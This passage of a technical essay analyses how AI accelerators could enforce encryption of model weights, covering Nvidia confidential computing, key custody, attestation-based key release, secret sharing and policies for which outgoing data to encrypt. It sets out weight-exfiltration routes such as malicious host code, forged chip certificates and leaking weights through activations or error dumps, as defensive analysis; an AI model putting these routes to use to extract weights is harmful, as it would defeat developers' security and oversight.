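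In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), at Huawei's research center in Zurich and ETH Zurich, showed that firmware changes alone can make an accelerator encrypt its results. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A. The model arrives encrypted, and the firmware removes the host's access to the relevant memory before the accelerator decrypts it. When the computation is finished, the firmware encrypts the results and only then lets the host read that memory again. It also checks the list of tasks before the run starts, because a malicious host could otherwise add an instruction to copy the weights out.

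Unlike Nvidia's system, this one does not need a trusted processor in the host computer, so a large and frequently attacked component no longer has to be secure. It comes close to the rule that enforced encryption needs, at least for one chip, because the host cannot see anything until the firmware has encrypted it. But it is a research prototype, and the researchers ran models of only up to 13 billion parameters on it. Those models fit on one accelerator, so the researchers did not have to protect the links between chips that a trillion-parameter model depends on.

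Software on the host can do even less. Petrie and Aarne point out that it cannot stop anyone from running a different program that has no such rules.

### What chips on the market already encrypt

Nvidia has extended encryption to more links with each generation.

Nvidia released confidential computing for general use on the H100 in February 2024, at first for one GPU at a time (Nvidia, 2024). The host's main processor and the GPU cannot read each other's protected memory, so they exchange data through unprotected memory that both can reach, which Nvidia calls an encrypted bounce buffer. The sender writes encrypted data there, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. Commands sent to the GPU over PCIe are also encrypted and signed.

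In this mode the GPU also blocks other devices from its protected memory, and its copying circuits cannot write outside that memory unless the hardware encrypts what they write. This is already very close to a gate, but it leaves some information readable. According to the slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the H100 encrypts the contents of messages between the driver and the GPU's management processor but not the bookkeeping data of the queue that holds them. That data helps an attacker locate things in memory but does not reveal any weights.

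The larger gap is NVLink, the connection between GPUs. A later mode for the H100 and its successor, the H200, puts eight GPUs and their four switches into one protected environment. Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance, so data travels between those GPUs as plaintext and the protected boundary has to enclose the whole group.

For **Blackwell**, Nvidia also supported only single GPUs at first. It has since added NVLink encryption and now offers protected groups of up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 server boards. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia had only suggested that this might be possible.

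Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200s and report that the hardware encrypts bulk copies over PCIe, the command channel, and traffic between GPUs. With encryption on, the NVLink switches can no longer copy a single message to many GPUs at once. The measured slowdowns depend heavily on the workload, and the discussion of large clusters covers them.

A customer can also rent part of such a server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of the B300, describes partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs behind shared switches. Software on the host sets up these partitions before the customer's environment starts, so the cloud company decides which GPUs are connected. If the links were unencrypted, the customer would have to trust the company to connect the right GPUs.

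Blackwell's NVL72 racks have a different weakness. Their host processor, Nvidia's Grace, does not support confidential computing, according to Nvidia's own comparison.

**Rubin.** Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at CES 2026 and says the platform's chips are in full production. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. The rack has 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors, which support confidential computing, unlike the Grace processors they replace. Nvidia lists encryption for the links between GPUs, between GPUs and host processors, and between host processors. For other devices, it uses a standard for encrypting PCIe in the link's own hardware. On the B200, the host's side of the PCIe encryption runs in software, on a single processor core per GPU. Rubin's network cards can encrypt traffic between racks.

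Within three generations, Nvidia has added encryption to nearly all the links an interlock would have to cover. Hardware no longer looks like the main obstacle to the first premise, at least when attackers do not open the chip package.

### The off switch

These products do not make encryption compulsory. Asad and Grunseid benchmarked the same models on the same GPUs with and without protection. To switch, they changed a single bit in each GPU's control registers and started the virtual machine in a different mode. Nvidia made the same comparison in its own benchmark. According to Gu and colleagues, the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. The GPUs also have a developer mode with debugging tools enabled.

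The switch poses little risk to a customer who rents GPUs. A cloud company cannot turn the protection off during a job, because that requires a reset. If it turns the protection off beforehand, attestation fails and the customer can withhold the key. But a laboratory that owns its GPUs, or an intruder who has taken over its administrators' accounts, can restart the machines in ordinary mode and load the weights there if they can get a readable copy or the key to an encrypted one.

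Nvidia could probably make confidential computing permanently on without inventing anything. It already burns a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory, and it could fix the mode in a similar way. Every buyer would then need a host processor that supports confidential computing, and would lose the features that Nvidia disables in this mode, including direct access to GPU memory for network cards. Many buyers have no secrets worth that trouble, so Nvidia has a good commercial reason to leave the choice to them.

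Removing the switch from a GPU would not be enough to enforce encryption, because the customer's own software on the host holds the key to whatever the GPU sends there. The hardware would also have to share keys only with devices that apply the same rule.

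## Who holds the keys that unlock the weights

Once a gate encrypts all the weights that leave a chip, a thief who copies the 2 TB file still needs a key to read it. The laboratory then has much less data to guard, but a key is much easier to carry off than the weights. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a sticky note. An egress limit strict enough to make copying the weights out take six months would let the key through in a quarter of a millisecond.

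The third premise, that only approved devices hold the keys, also depends on which devices count as approved. The gate encrypts data for any device whose key is on its permitted list, and that device can then decrypt the weights. Anyone who can add a key to the list can therefore leak the model without breaking the encryption.

### Three kinds of key

A laboratory that trains a model and then runs it on other people's chips needs keys for three purposes.

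| | Session key | Storage key | Deployment key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Data moving between chips in one job | Checkpoints on drives | A finished model sent to chosen chips |
| How long someone needs it | Until the job ends | As long as the checkpoint matters | As long as the customer may run the model |
| What a thief could read with it | One chip's traffic during the job | The whole checkpoint | The whole finished model |
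| What happens if it is lost | The chips agree on a new one | Nobody can read the checkpoint | The developer sends it again |

Session keys cause the least trouble, because the hardware can make new ones for each job and erase them afterwards. On the Blackwell servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

Storage keys must remain available after the chips that wrote the checkpoints are retired. The cloud company CoreWeave lets customers encrypt their stored data with keys from their own key manager, even one in another company's cloud, which keeps the keys away from CoreWeave. But the customer's administrators control the key manager, so an intruder who takes over their accounts may be able to decrypt a checkpoint on any computer.

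Enforced encryption needs strict control of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's recommendation that, for the top two security levels, the hardware should generate the key inside the protected environment and keep it there. They add that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights unreadable even to itself from the start of training, although one insecure backup could undo this protection.

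A deployment key can work as in *Tessera*, where the developer encrypts the model's key for the device that will run the model. A thousand devices could all use the same encrypted model file, but each would need its own very short message containing the encrypted key.

Corvex (2026), a GPU infrastructure provider, announced a similar data-center product, in which the model's builder holds the keys and releases them only to machines that pass attestation. The product transfers the keys using a method designed to withstand quantum computers, because someone could otherwise record the transfer today and decrypt it years later, when the weights might still be valuable.

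### Connecting four chips

Under the cluster-formation protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose for FlexHEG, the hardware could distribute session keys without giving them to the operator. Suppose a laboratory spreads a model over four accelerators, each of which has to send results to the other three.

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which, using a unique ID for each chip. Four chips that all talk to each other have 12 one-way connections.
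2. A's guarantee processor reads the declaration and finds that it has to send data to B, C and D.
3. It obtains the public keys of B, C and D, either from an outside authority or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the engine that encrypts A's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key three times, once with each public key, and sends one copy to each chip.
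6. The guarantee processors of B, C and D decrypt their copies with their private keys. They can also check whether A has permission to send them data.
7. They load A's key into the engines that decrypt incoming data, and A can start sending.

B, C and D do the same for their own outgoing data. The group ends up with four session keys, and each chip has sent an encrypted copy of its key to each of the other three, making 12 copies in all. Each chip encrypts outgoing data with its own key and decrypts incoming data with the sender's key.

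Step 3 provides most of the protection against theft. If an intruder declares a laptop as the fifth member of the group, A's guarantee processor finds no approved public key for it and so cannot send it the session key. The laptop could record all the traffic between the chips but not read any of it.

The intruder might instead declare a fifth accelerator, E, which is a genuine approved chip in another company's data center. Whether this works depends on how A looks up the keys.

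With **central approval**, A's guarantee processor asks an outside governance system for permission to send data to the chips on its list. The system returns those chips' public keys and an approval certificate, which can include limits on time or bandwidth. This process gives the system the cluster's layout before the job starts, so it can reject E. Petrie and Aarne think this transparency could help with international coordination.

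The drawback is that the laboratory has to report every cluster and wait for an answer whenever it changes one. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped about once every three hours. Not every interruption requires a new chip, but when one does, the laboratory would have to wait for an answer before using the changed cluster, and an approver that worked only office hours would leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

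With a **local table**, the chips can form a cluster without contacting anyone. The manufacturer would typically supply the table, and Nvidia already supports something similar for checking attestation on machines with no network connection. A table of every approved chip in the world would include E, so the intruder's declaration would succeed. E would still encrypt the weights before sending them elsewhere, but whoever controls E could run the model. To prevent this, the laboratory needs a table that lists only its own and its partners' chips, and must control who can edit it.

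Some network switches add up results from several chips as the data passes through. To do this, a switch must decrypt the data, so it would also have to be an approved device, with its own keys and the same protections as the accelerators.

The protocol does not limit the damage well if one chip is compromised. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so an attacker who extracts D's keys can read everything that A, B and C send. The attacker can also forge messages from those chips, because the same session keys produce valid authentication tags. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a digest of its past transmissions with its private key, which D does not have. This would expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the data. A separate key for each connection would limit what the attacker could read, but A would have to encrypt the same data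 three times to send it to B, C and D, and the number of encryptions would grow with the size of the cluster.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

The cluster-formation protocol checks which chips take part in a job, but not which programs run on them. This matters less if every chip has a gate, because the gate encrypts the weights no matter which program sends them. Today's commercial chips have no compulsory gate, so a developer who wants to run a model on a customer's machines must also check the software before handing over the key.

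The usual solution is to release the key only after attestation. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the model arrives encrypted, and a program inside the protected environment requests the key from an outside server called a key broker. The broker releases the key only after the hardware has proved what software it is running.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the fingerprints of the software allowed to run the model, as OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign the manifest.

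A machine gets the model's key from the broker in roughly the following way. The broker sends a random challenge that it will accept only once, so nobody can reuse evidence from an earlier session. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys, and its hardware signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the fingerprint of the running software and the temporary public key. The broker verifies the signatures and the certificates behind them, checks that no certificate has been revoked, and compares the fingerprint with the manifest. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine. An attacker who passes off another machine's evidence as their own gets a reply that only the other machine can decrypt.

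The broker also has to know in advance which manifest applies. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves hostile software, sign it with their own keys and submit it along with the request.

OPAQUE says it has carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The company also says that two independent builds of its software gave the same output for all 5,948 files. That is good evidence that the build is reproducible, but little evidence about whether an attacker could get the key.

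The public version tests much less. Its demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique ran it with the approved fingerprint and then with a different one, and the broker released the key only for the approved one. All 91 cases in the test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The weights end up in plaintext on the GPU, so a developer would need to test that check on the actual machines before sending them a valuable model.

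The standard is also narrower than enforced encryption. It controls whether a machine gets the key, but it does not make the machine encrypt the weights when they leave it again.

### Hardware that decrypts for anyone who asks

Many companies keep important keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that encrypts and decrypts on request but never gives out the key. An intruder cannot copy the key, but one who takes over an account with permission to use the module can send it encrypted data and get plaintext back. The thief can get the weights this way even though the third premise is literally true, since the key never leaves the device.

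To prevent this, the hardware has to control where the plaintext goes as well as who holds the key. An approved accelerator should decrypt weights only into its own protected memory, which data can leave only through the gate. It should have no command that returns plaintext to the requester.

*Tessera* also ties the model's key to an approved program. The developer encrypts the key together with a fingerprint of that program, and the secure part of the chip compares the fingerprint with the program making the request. No software can read the chip's private key.

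The approved program itself remains a risk. Siddique points out that software with an export function still has that function after passing attestation. On a chip without a gate, someone has to find the function by reviewing the code.

### A leaked manufacturer key

Someone who extracts one chip's private key can impersonate that chip. A leak of the manufacturer's certificate-signing key would be much worse, because the thief could certify any number of laptops as genuine accelerators. A key broker that relied on those certificates would accept forged attestation from each of them.

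Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a similar attack on cloud accounts, in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens for government email and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, Microsoft's Storm-0558 investigation found that the stolen key was meant for consumer accounts and that the enterprise system accepted it only because of a validation failure. For AI chips, this suggests that a key for certifying gaming cards should never be able to certify a data-center accelerator.

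Keys built into hardware are difficult to replace. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* covers an alleged leak of keys that Sony burns into the console's processor. Sony could change the keys in future consoles, but not in those it has already sold. An AI chip with a fixed key for checking other chips' certificates would have the same problem.

New guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends using a signing key for no more than 90 days in systems where a breach would do the most damage. This limit would help less with chips, because a chip's certificate has to remain valid for years and a thief with an old signing key could create a new certificate and backdate it.

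A table of individual chips is a better defence, because a laptop with a forged certificate would not be listed in it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, where several countries rely on the same chips, each party monitoring the factory publish its own table so that outsiders can compare them. A laboratory can also narrow the list to the chips it has bought and inspected.

None of this helps if the thief has extracted the private key of a chip on the list. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the authorised chip or from someone who has its key. The table still limits the thief to impersonating chips they have broken into, and the laboratory can remove a chip once it discovers the theft.

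### Losing the key

A storage key is safest inside a chip that never releases it, but chips fail. FlexHEG's enclosure would also erase its keys when it detects tampering, even if the detection is a false alarm. If the chip held the only copy of the key, the laboratory could no longer decrypt the weights and would lose the model.

The laboratory could encrypt the storage key for several approved devices in different buildings. It could also use secret sharing to split the key among several custodians, so that a subset of them can recover it together.

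In the simplest version, any two of three custodians can recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The laboratory draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. They replace the line with a curve if recovering the key must take more than two custodians.

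Requiring more shares to recover the key makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each custodian independently has a 2% chance of giving their share to a thief and a 2% chance of losing it.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | About 10% | 1 in 300 million |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
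| 5 of 5 | 1 in 300 million | About 10% |

Requiring three of five custodians makes both outcomes far less likely than relying on one. The real risks are higher than these numbers, because custodians who work for the same company or use the same software may fail together.

If three custodians combine their shares of the key on a laptop, the key is then on an unapproved device. The custodians should instead encrypt their shares for an approved chip, which reassembles the key internally.

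### Approval by k of n parties

Secret sharing protects an existing key, but somebody also has to decide which devices go on the list. The hardware can require at least k of n named parties to agree on that decision.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor install an update to the rules it applies only when a set number, k, of authorised signers have signed it. The processor computes a digest of the update and checks each signature against it. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each authorised signer only once.

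The same check could control additions to the list of approved devices. The parties would sign a statement that names the model, the receiving chip and an expiry date, since a more general approval could be reused for a different chip. Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring more signatures for bigger changes. A laboratory might require two signatures to replace a broken accelerator in a rack and five to approve a new data center.

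Requiring several signers protects well against a single dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over one administrator's account. It protects less well against a mistake that all the signers share. If five signers rely on the same forged certificate, they will approve a laptop as readily as a single signer would.

An attacker who gets k signatures once could also do lasting damage, because an update can change who approves later updates. The signers would also find it difficult to prove that they have not secretly approved an extra device. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably take evidence from every device that contains the signing key. This would be a particular problem if the signers were rival governments, and whether such governments would share control is a political question.

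### Taking a key back

A developer may want to withdraw a model from a customer who breaks the contract, or from a chip that turns out to have a security flaw. If the chip checks with a central authority before every job, the authority can refuse the next request. A chip that uses a local table will keep accepting the old entry until someone updates the table. NIST's guidance on cloud tokens describes the same limitation. Biometric Update reports that a token cannot always be revoked everywhere if services can validate it without contacting a central server.

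If permission to run a model expires by default, revoking it does not require reaching every chip. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop running the model and erase the key. The Agentic AI Foundation article cautions that the software's own record of stopping does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

FlexHEG's expiring licences work in a similar way. Each licence can also specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, which forces the operator to install updates. Operators can deliver licences to an isolated data center through a one-way link that lets no data out.

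The chip needs a secure way to measure time. If it counts processor cycles instead of days, an operator could leave it switched off and save the remaining licence time for later. A three-month licence might let a customer who has lost the developer's trust keep the model for another three months, but if licences last only a day, a short failure of the licensing service could shut down every customer.

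All these measures depend on the chip following the rule and on the key staying inside it. If a thief has already copied the key and the encrypted file, removing the chip from the list won't stop the thief from decrypting that file. The laboratory can encrypt the next version of the model under a new key, but this doesn't protect the version already stolen.

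## Deciding which outgoing data must be encrypted

Encryption keys protect only the data that the gate encrypts, however well a laboratory guards them. The second premise requires the gate to encrypt every transfer from which someone could recover the weights. An accelerator sends out many kinds of data, and most of them depend on the weights in some way, so somebody has to decide which kinds the gate must encrypt.

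### What an accelerator sends out

These are the main kinds of data that leave an accelerator while a laboratory trains or runs a large model.

| Data | Who needs to read it | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | Other accelerators that run or train the model | Everything in the shard |
| Gradients (how training should change each weight) | Other accelerators in the training run | One step's changes; the whole model if someone has the starting weights and every step |
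| Optimizer state (records that training keeps for each weight) | Accelerators that continue the training | Often everything, because it can include a copy of the weights |
| Activations (results that one layer passes to the next) | The accelerator that computes the next layer | Little in one result, but possibly a whole layer in many |
| Cached attention data (stored results for text the model has already processed) | Accelerators that continue the same conversation | About as much as activations |
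| Checkpoints | Accelerators that resume training or run the finished model | Everything |
| Logs | The operator and the laboratory's engineers | Almost nothing, if they are genuine |
| Error reports | Engineers, and sometimes the chip's manufacturer | Anything from nothing to a full copy of the memory |
| Model outputs | Users | A little in each answer |

In normal operation, people need to read only the logs, error reports and outputs. All other data goes to other accelerators or to storage for their later use. The gate could therefore encrypt that data so only approved devices can read it, and most people would not notice.

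Optimizer state usually includes a full copy of the model's weights, although its name doesn't suggest this. The most common training methods store three 4-byte numbers for each weight: two running averages and a more precise copy of the weight itself. For a model with a trillion weights, the optimizer state takes up 12 TB, and a thief needs only the 4 TB containing the copy of the weights to steal the model.

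Gradients contain no weights, but they determine how the weights change. In the simplest form of training, each step applies this rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The starting weights usually come from a random number generator. Someone who knows the generator's starting value, the step sizes and every gradient can therefore recompute the trained weights. A single gradient is far less useful, so an eavesdropper would have to intercept gradients throughout the training run.

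Activations can reveal the weights directly. Suppose a layer has the weights 2 and 3 in its first row, and 1 and −1 in its second. The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 1), which is the first column of the weights. The input (0, 1) gives (3, −1), the second column. Recovering the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs this way would take 10,000 such calculations, which an accelerator can do in a moment. An eavesdropper who cannot choose the inputs could still collect enough pairs of inputs and outputs to solve for the weights, although rounding would make the answer less exact.

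### Why a label proves nothing

An interlock cannot tell from a block of outgoing bytes whether it holds weights, activations or gradients, because a 16-bit number has the same format in each case and the block contains no record of where it came from. Software can attach a label, but an attacker who controls that software also controls the label.

Inspecting the contents of outgoing data doesn't help much. Weights may have a recognisable statistical pattern, but malicious code can shuffle them, add other numbers to them or encrypt them with its own key. The result looks like random data, as do many legitimate compressed files.

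Even an accurate label can also fail to show that an output reveals weights. The outputs of the tiny layer above really are activations, because the chip computed them by multiplying an input by the layer's weights. To recognize the leak, the gate would have to detect that the input was (1, 0) and that the outputs were therefore copies of weights. Designers can choose from four broad policies, which differ mainly in how much information about the computation the gate needs. They can also restrict any of the four to models whose training computation exceeded a high threshold.

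### Encrypting everything except a short list

The gate can avoid the problem by encrypting all outgoing data by default. It then has to recognise only a few exceptions, such as the model's answers, fault codes and the network addresses needed to deliver the data.

*GuardNN* (2020), a design for an AI accelerator, builds this policy into the chip's instruction set, the list of commands the chip accepts. The host computer chooses which operations the accelerator performs, but no command can make it output private data in plaintext, so the data's secrecy doesn't depend on the host sending the right commands in the right order. Each command's running time also doesn't depend on the secret values, so the host cannot learn them by timing the chip.

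A hostile host could still spoil the results by giving the accelerator the wrong commands. This matters to a customer who relies on the results, but a thief gains nothing from a wrong result that is encrypted. Enforced encryption therefore mainly needs to keep data secret, which is easier than guaranteeing a correct computation.

The exceptions determine how well the policy works. Suppose the chip may report one 4-byte number every ten seconds to show how well training is going. Even if malicious code replaced every report with a piece of the weights, leaking the 2 TB model would take about 160,000 years. But an error report containing a full copy of an H100's memory could leak 80 GB at once. The gate should let a short fault code through but encrypt a memory dump for an approved machine where engineers can examine it. The model's answers are a harder case, since they have to be both long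 and readable.

Encrypting more data also takes more computing power, but the inconvenience may be a bigger problem. Engineers often print activations or gradients to find out why a training run is failing, and they would need an approved environment to do this. A weather service that uses the same chips has no weights to protect, but it needs readable forecasts. Applying the policy to every chip all the time would inconvenience many customers to protect the weights of a few laboratories.

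### Encrypting what the software labels as weights

Under the least disruptive policy, the program marks its weights and the gate encrypts any data carrying the mark. All other data leaves the chip as before, so engineers can keep using their tools and the weather service is unaffected.

Having the program mark which data must be encrypted protects the weights from an eavesdropper or a curious cloud administrator, provided that the program has no malicious code or relevant bugs. It fails against malicious code on the chip, which is the case where enforced encryption should add most to confidential computing. A few hostile lines in a software library would send the weights out unmarked and therefore unencrypted. A programmer could cause the same leak by forgetting that the optimizer state contains a copy of the weights and leaving it unmarked.

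Labels are more useful if someone has reviewed the program that writes them and the chip runs only that program. The review then provides most of the protection, because the gate cannot detect false labels.

### Checking a declared computation

Instead of asking what a block of data is, the hardware can ask how the chip produced it. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare their workloads as a compute graph, a record of each operation, the data it used and the data it produced. A very small one might read:

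1. Load the weights W.
2. Load the text x.
3. Multiply W and x to get y.
4. Encrypt y and send it to chip B.

For enforced encryption, a checker would look at every step that sends data out unencrypted and trace its inputs back through the graph. It could accept the final step that picks the next word of an answer, and reject a step that sends W or y. Accelerators mostly perform a limited set of operations on large tables of numbers, so the number of different operations to handle is manageable.

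With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor checks the graph once and then confirms that the chips follow it. This suits a model that performs the same steps for every input.

In many large models, the routes that data takes between chips depend on the text being processed. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router picks which of them will process each word. Nobody can therefore list beforehand which chip will send data to which. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires an exact record of the computation, but it matters less for encryption, because the developer can declare all the possible routes and the gate can encrypt every one.

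There is also a theoretical limit, because no checking program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it sends out weights in plaintext. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to all non-trivial program behaviours. For example, a program could run a calculation and leak the weights only if the calculation ends. To classify every such program correctly, the checker would have to determine whether any given calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

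The theorem rules out a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, but a checker could still reject anything it can't analyse. That would be safe, though it would sometimes turn away harmless work. Developers could then rewrite rejected programs in a form the checker can analyse, for example without loops whose length depends on the data. Petrie and colleagues note that a fully automatic rule has to cope with any future workload, whereas an operator who must demonstrate compliance can structure the work so that it is easy to check.

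With a dynamic declaration, the software reports each operation as it performs it. The hardware does not have to predict what a program might do, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. For a mixture-of-experts model, the log records which experts the router picked.

The main difficulty is the size of the log. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator performs ten operations per second and that each operation takes 1 KB to describe. One chip would therefore produce 10 KB of log per second, 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB, and a million would produce 10 GB. No single device could store that much data for long, so the chips would have to divide up the checking or summarise the log as they go. Ten operations per second also looks low, since a GPU can run thousands of short operations per second. The log would probably need to describe repeated steps much more compactly.

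Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could check the log periodically, for instance whenever they save the weights. Periodic checks may be enough to show that a developer exceeded a limit on training, but they might detect a theft only after the weights have left the chip. To prevent theft, the gate would have to hold or encrypt each block until the check has finished.

To check that the declaration is true, the guarantee processor can read the accelerator's instructions as they arrive, if the accelerator can be trusted to follow them. Otherwise, it can recompute a random part of each result and check that it matches.

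Random recomputation is surprisingly cheap. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes about 10^12 multiplications, but rechecking one of the 100 million entries in the result takes only 10,000. If a share f of the entries is false and the processor checks k of them at random, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose malicious code replaces one entry in a thousand with a stolen weight, and the processor checks 20 entries of each result. The processor has about a 2% chance of detecting each altered result, so on average the code could alter about 50 results, leaking about 10 MB of the 2 TB model, before it was caught. Spreading the weights more thinly wouldn't help the thief, because the amount leaked per result would fall in proportion to the chance of detection.

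However, chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the processor has to tolerate small deviations, and the code could hide weights in the last digits. Recomputation also checks only the arithmetic. The tiny layer's output of (2, 1) would pass because it is the correct answer for the input (1, 0).

**Restricting the software.** An easier option would be to let developers use the accelerator only through an approved software framework with no command for sending data out unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch, but warn that code not written with security in mind may have vulnerabilities. Any gap in the framework would let an attacker send data out unencrypted.

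Of these options, Petrie and Aarne think dynamic logging with automatic checks would be the most significant breakthrough, though in April 2025 they expected it to need a lot more research. It seems better suited to approving exceptions than to protecting all outgoing data. If the gate encrypts everything by default, an operation that the checker cannot interpret will inconvenience the engineers but won't cause a leak.

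### A chip whose program fixes every transfer

Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, have built hardware that comes close to using a static declaration. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes security extensions that they added to Graphcore's GC200 chip.

The chip has about 900 MB of memory, divided among 1,472 small cores. A compiler translates the developer's code into instructions for the chip. Because reading this memory always takes the same time, the compiler can plan every calculation and transfer before the job starts. The finished program specifies when the chip will read training data and save a checkpoint, and where it will write the trained model. On a GPU, software on the host makes many of these decisions during the run.

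A laboratory that wanted to train a model with other organisations' data would compile the program on a trusted computer, along with a manifest that describes the job. Those organisations could review the source code, compile it themselves and check that they get the same result. They would release their keys only after the chip attested that it was about to run this job. The chip encrypts its checkpoints, and it encrypts the trained model with a key that only the recipients named in the manifest receive.

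The encryption engines sit between the cores and the PCIe connection to the host, and can handle 32 GB per second in each direction. The program selects which outgoing packets they encrypt by setting one bit in the packet header, and the engines let packets without that bit through unchanged. The earlier *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) also describes a range of addresses for public data, where traffic bypasses the engines. Even an encrypted checkpoint comes with some readable information, so that the host can resume reading the training data from the right place.

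The hardware therefore relies on labels, and the security comes from reviewing the program that writes them and keeping it fixed. If every reviewer missed a line that sends the weights out without the encryption bit, the chip would send them unencrypted. The compiler also chooses the nonces, so a hostile program could expose data by reusing one. To enforce encryption, the engines would have to decide what to encrypt and choose the nonces themselves.

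Vaswani and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed the training of three image-recognition models on one chip. The largest took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. For the smallest model the overhead was 58%, because preparing the chip and clearing it afterwards took a long time compared with the training. Encrypting data during the run accounted for 4% of the overhead. The extensions use less than 1% of the chip's area.

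These are encouraging numbers for traffic between a chip and its host, but the largest of the three models has fewer than two million weights. The 2 TB model would fill the memory of more than 2,200 such chips, so it would depend on links between chips, which the prototype does not encrypt. The prototype also cannot yet resume securely from a checkpoint. The experiment shows that a compiler can fix every transfer in advance for a small, regular model, but not that it can do so for a large model with a router.

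### Tracking data inside the chip

The hardware could also track the weights as the chip uses them, a technique called taint tracking. It would attach a tag to the weights when they arrive and give the same tag to anything the chip computes from them. A program could then rename, shuffle or re-encrypt the weights without removing the tag.

No one appears to have built this for model weights, but protecting training data is a closely analogous problem. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that lets an outside company train a model on patient records. The records stay on the hospital's own accelerator, and the company's program sends back only gradients. Since gradients can reveal something about individual patients, the program is supposed to limit their size and add random noise before sending them, but the hospital cannot easily verify that it does.

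DataGuard makes the chip verify whether data is sensitive. The chip tags every result as sensitive by default, regardless of how the program labels it. Only a special instruction that adds noise from a source the program cannot control can change that tag. A second instruction checks that the gradients were small enough for the noise to hide any one contribution. A counter records how many rounds of data the program has prepared for release, because each round reveals a little more information. Trusted software on the host reads the tags and blocks the release of anything that fails these tests.

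If the program applies the noise instruction to patient records instead of gradients, the noise hides the records just as well, and the release still counts towards the limit. DataGuard can therefore use the chip's last operation on the data to decide whether it must be encrypted, without identifying what the data is.

The tags add little overhead. Each one-byte tag covers 512 bytes of data, so a 2 TB model would need about 4 GB of tags. In simulations of four accelerator designs, the average slowdown was between 0.09% and 0.20%, and the extra circuits took up less than 0.01% of the chip's area. The slowdown was small partly because the basic version rarely has to look up the tags of the data going into a calculation, since almost every result is sensitive anyway. An extended version that does look them up slowed the accelerators by 0.31% to 0.55% on average.

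This suggests that tracking weights would be practical on some chips. Sanjaya and colleagues designed DataGuard for accelerators with a simple, regular flow of data, such as Google's TPUs. They say it does not work on GPUs, because it cannot follow data through the caches, and does not track anything the host's processor computes. The GPU limitation is serious because most large models run on GPUs.

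DataGuard also forbids a program from choosing its next step based on sensitive data, because the choice can leak information. For example, a program could send a harmless 1 whenever a secret bit is 1, and a harmless 0 otherwise. But the router in a mixture-of-experts model makes this kind of choice, using numbers computed from the weights. A tracking system for such models would have to treat routing as a special case.

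The analogy fails when data has to leave the chip. Everything a model produces depends on its weights, so all of it would carry the tag, including the answers to users. Adding noise solves this problem for patient records because training can average the noise out over many contributions. No known equivalent makes a model's answer provably free of information about the weights and still useful, so tracking gives the same result as encrypting everything whenever the chip is running a model. Tracking's main advantage is that the weather service, whose forecasts carry no tag, can use the same chip without exceptions.

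### Encrypting only above a compute threshold

Another way to avoid burdening small users is the compute threshold in the 2024 interim report on FlexHEG, which lets weights leave unencrypted until their training has passed a set amount of computation. The report does not specify the amount. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that used 10^26 operations as its threshold for reporting a model to the government. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 16,000 H100s would take about six months to reach that number.

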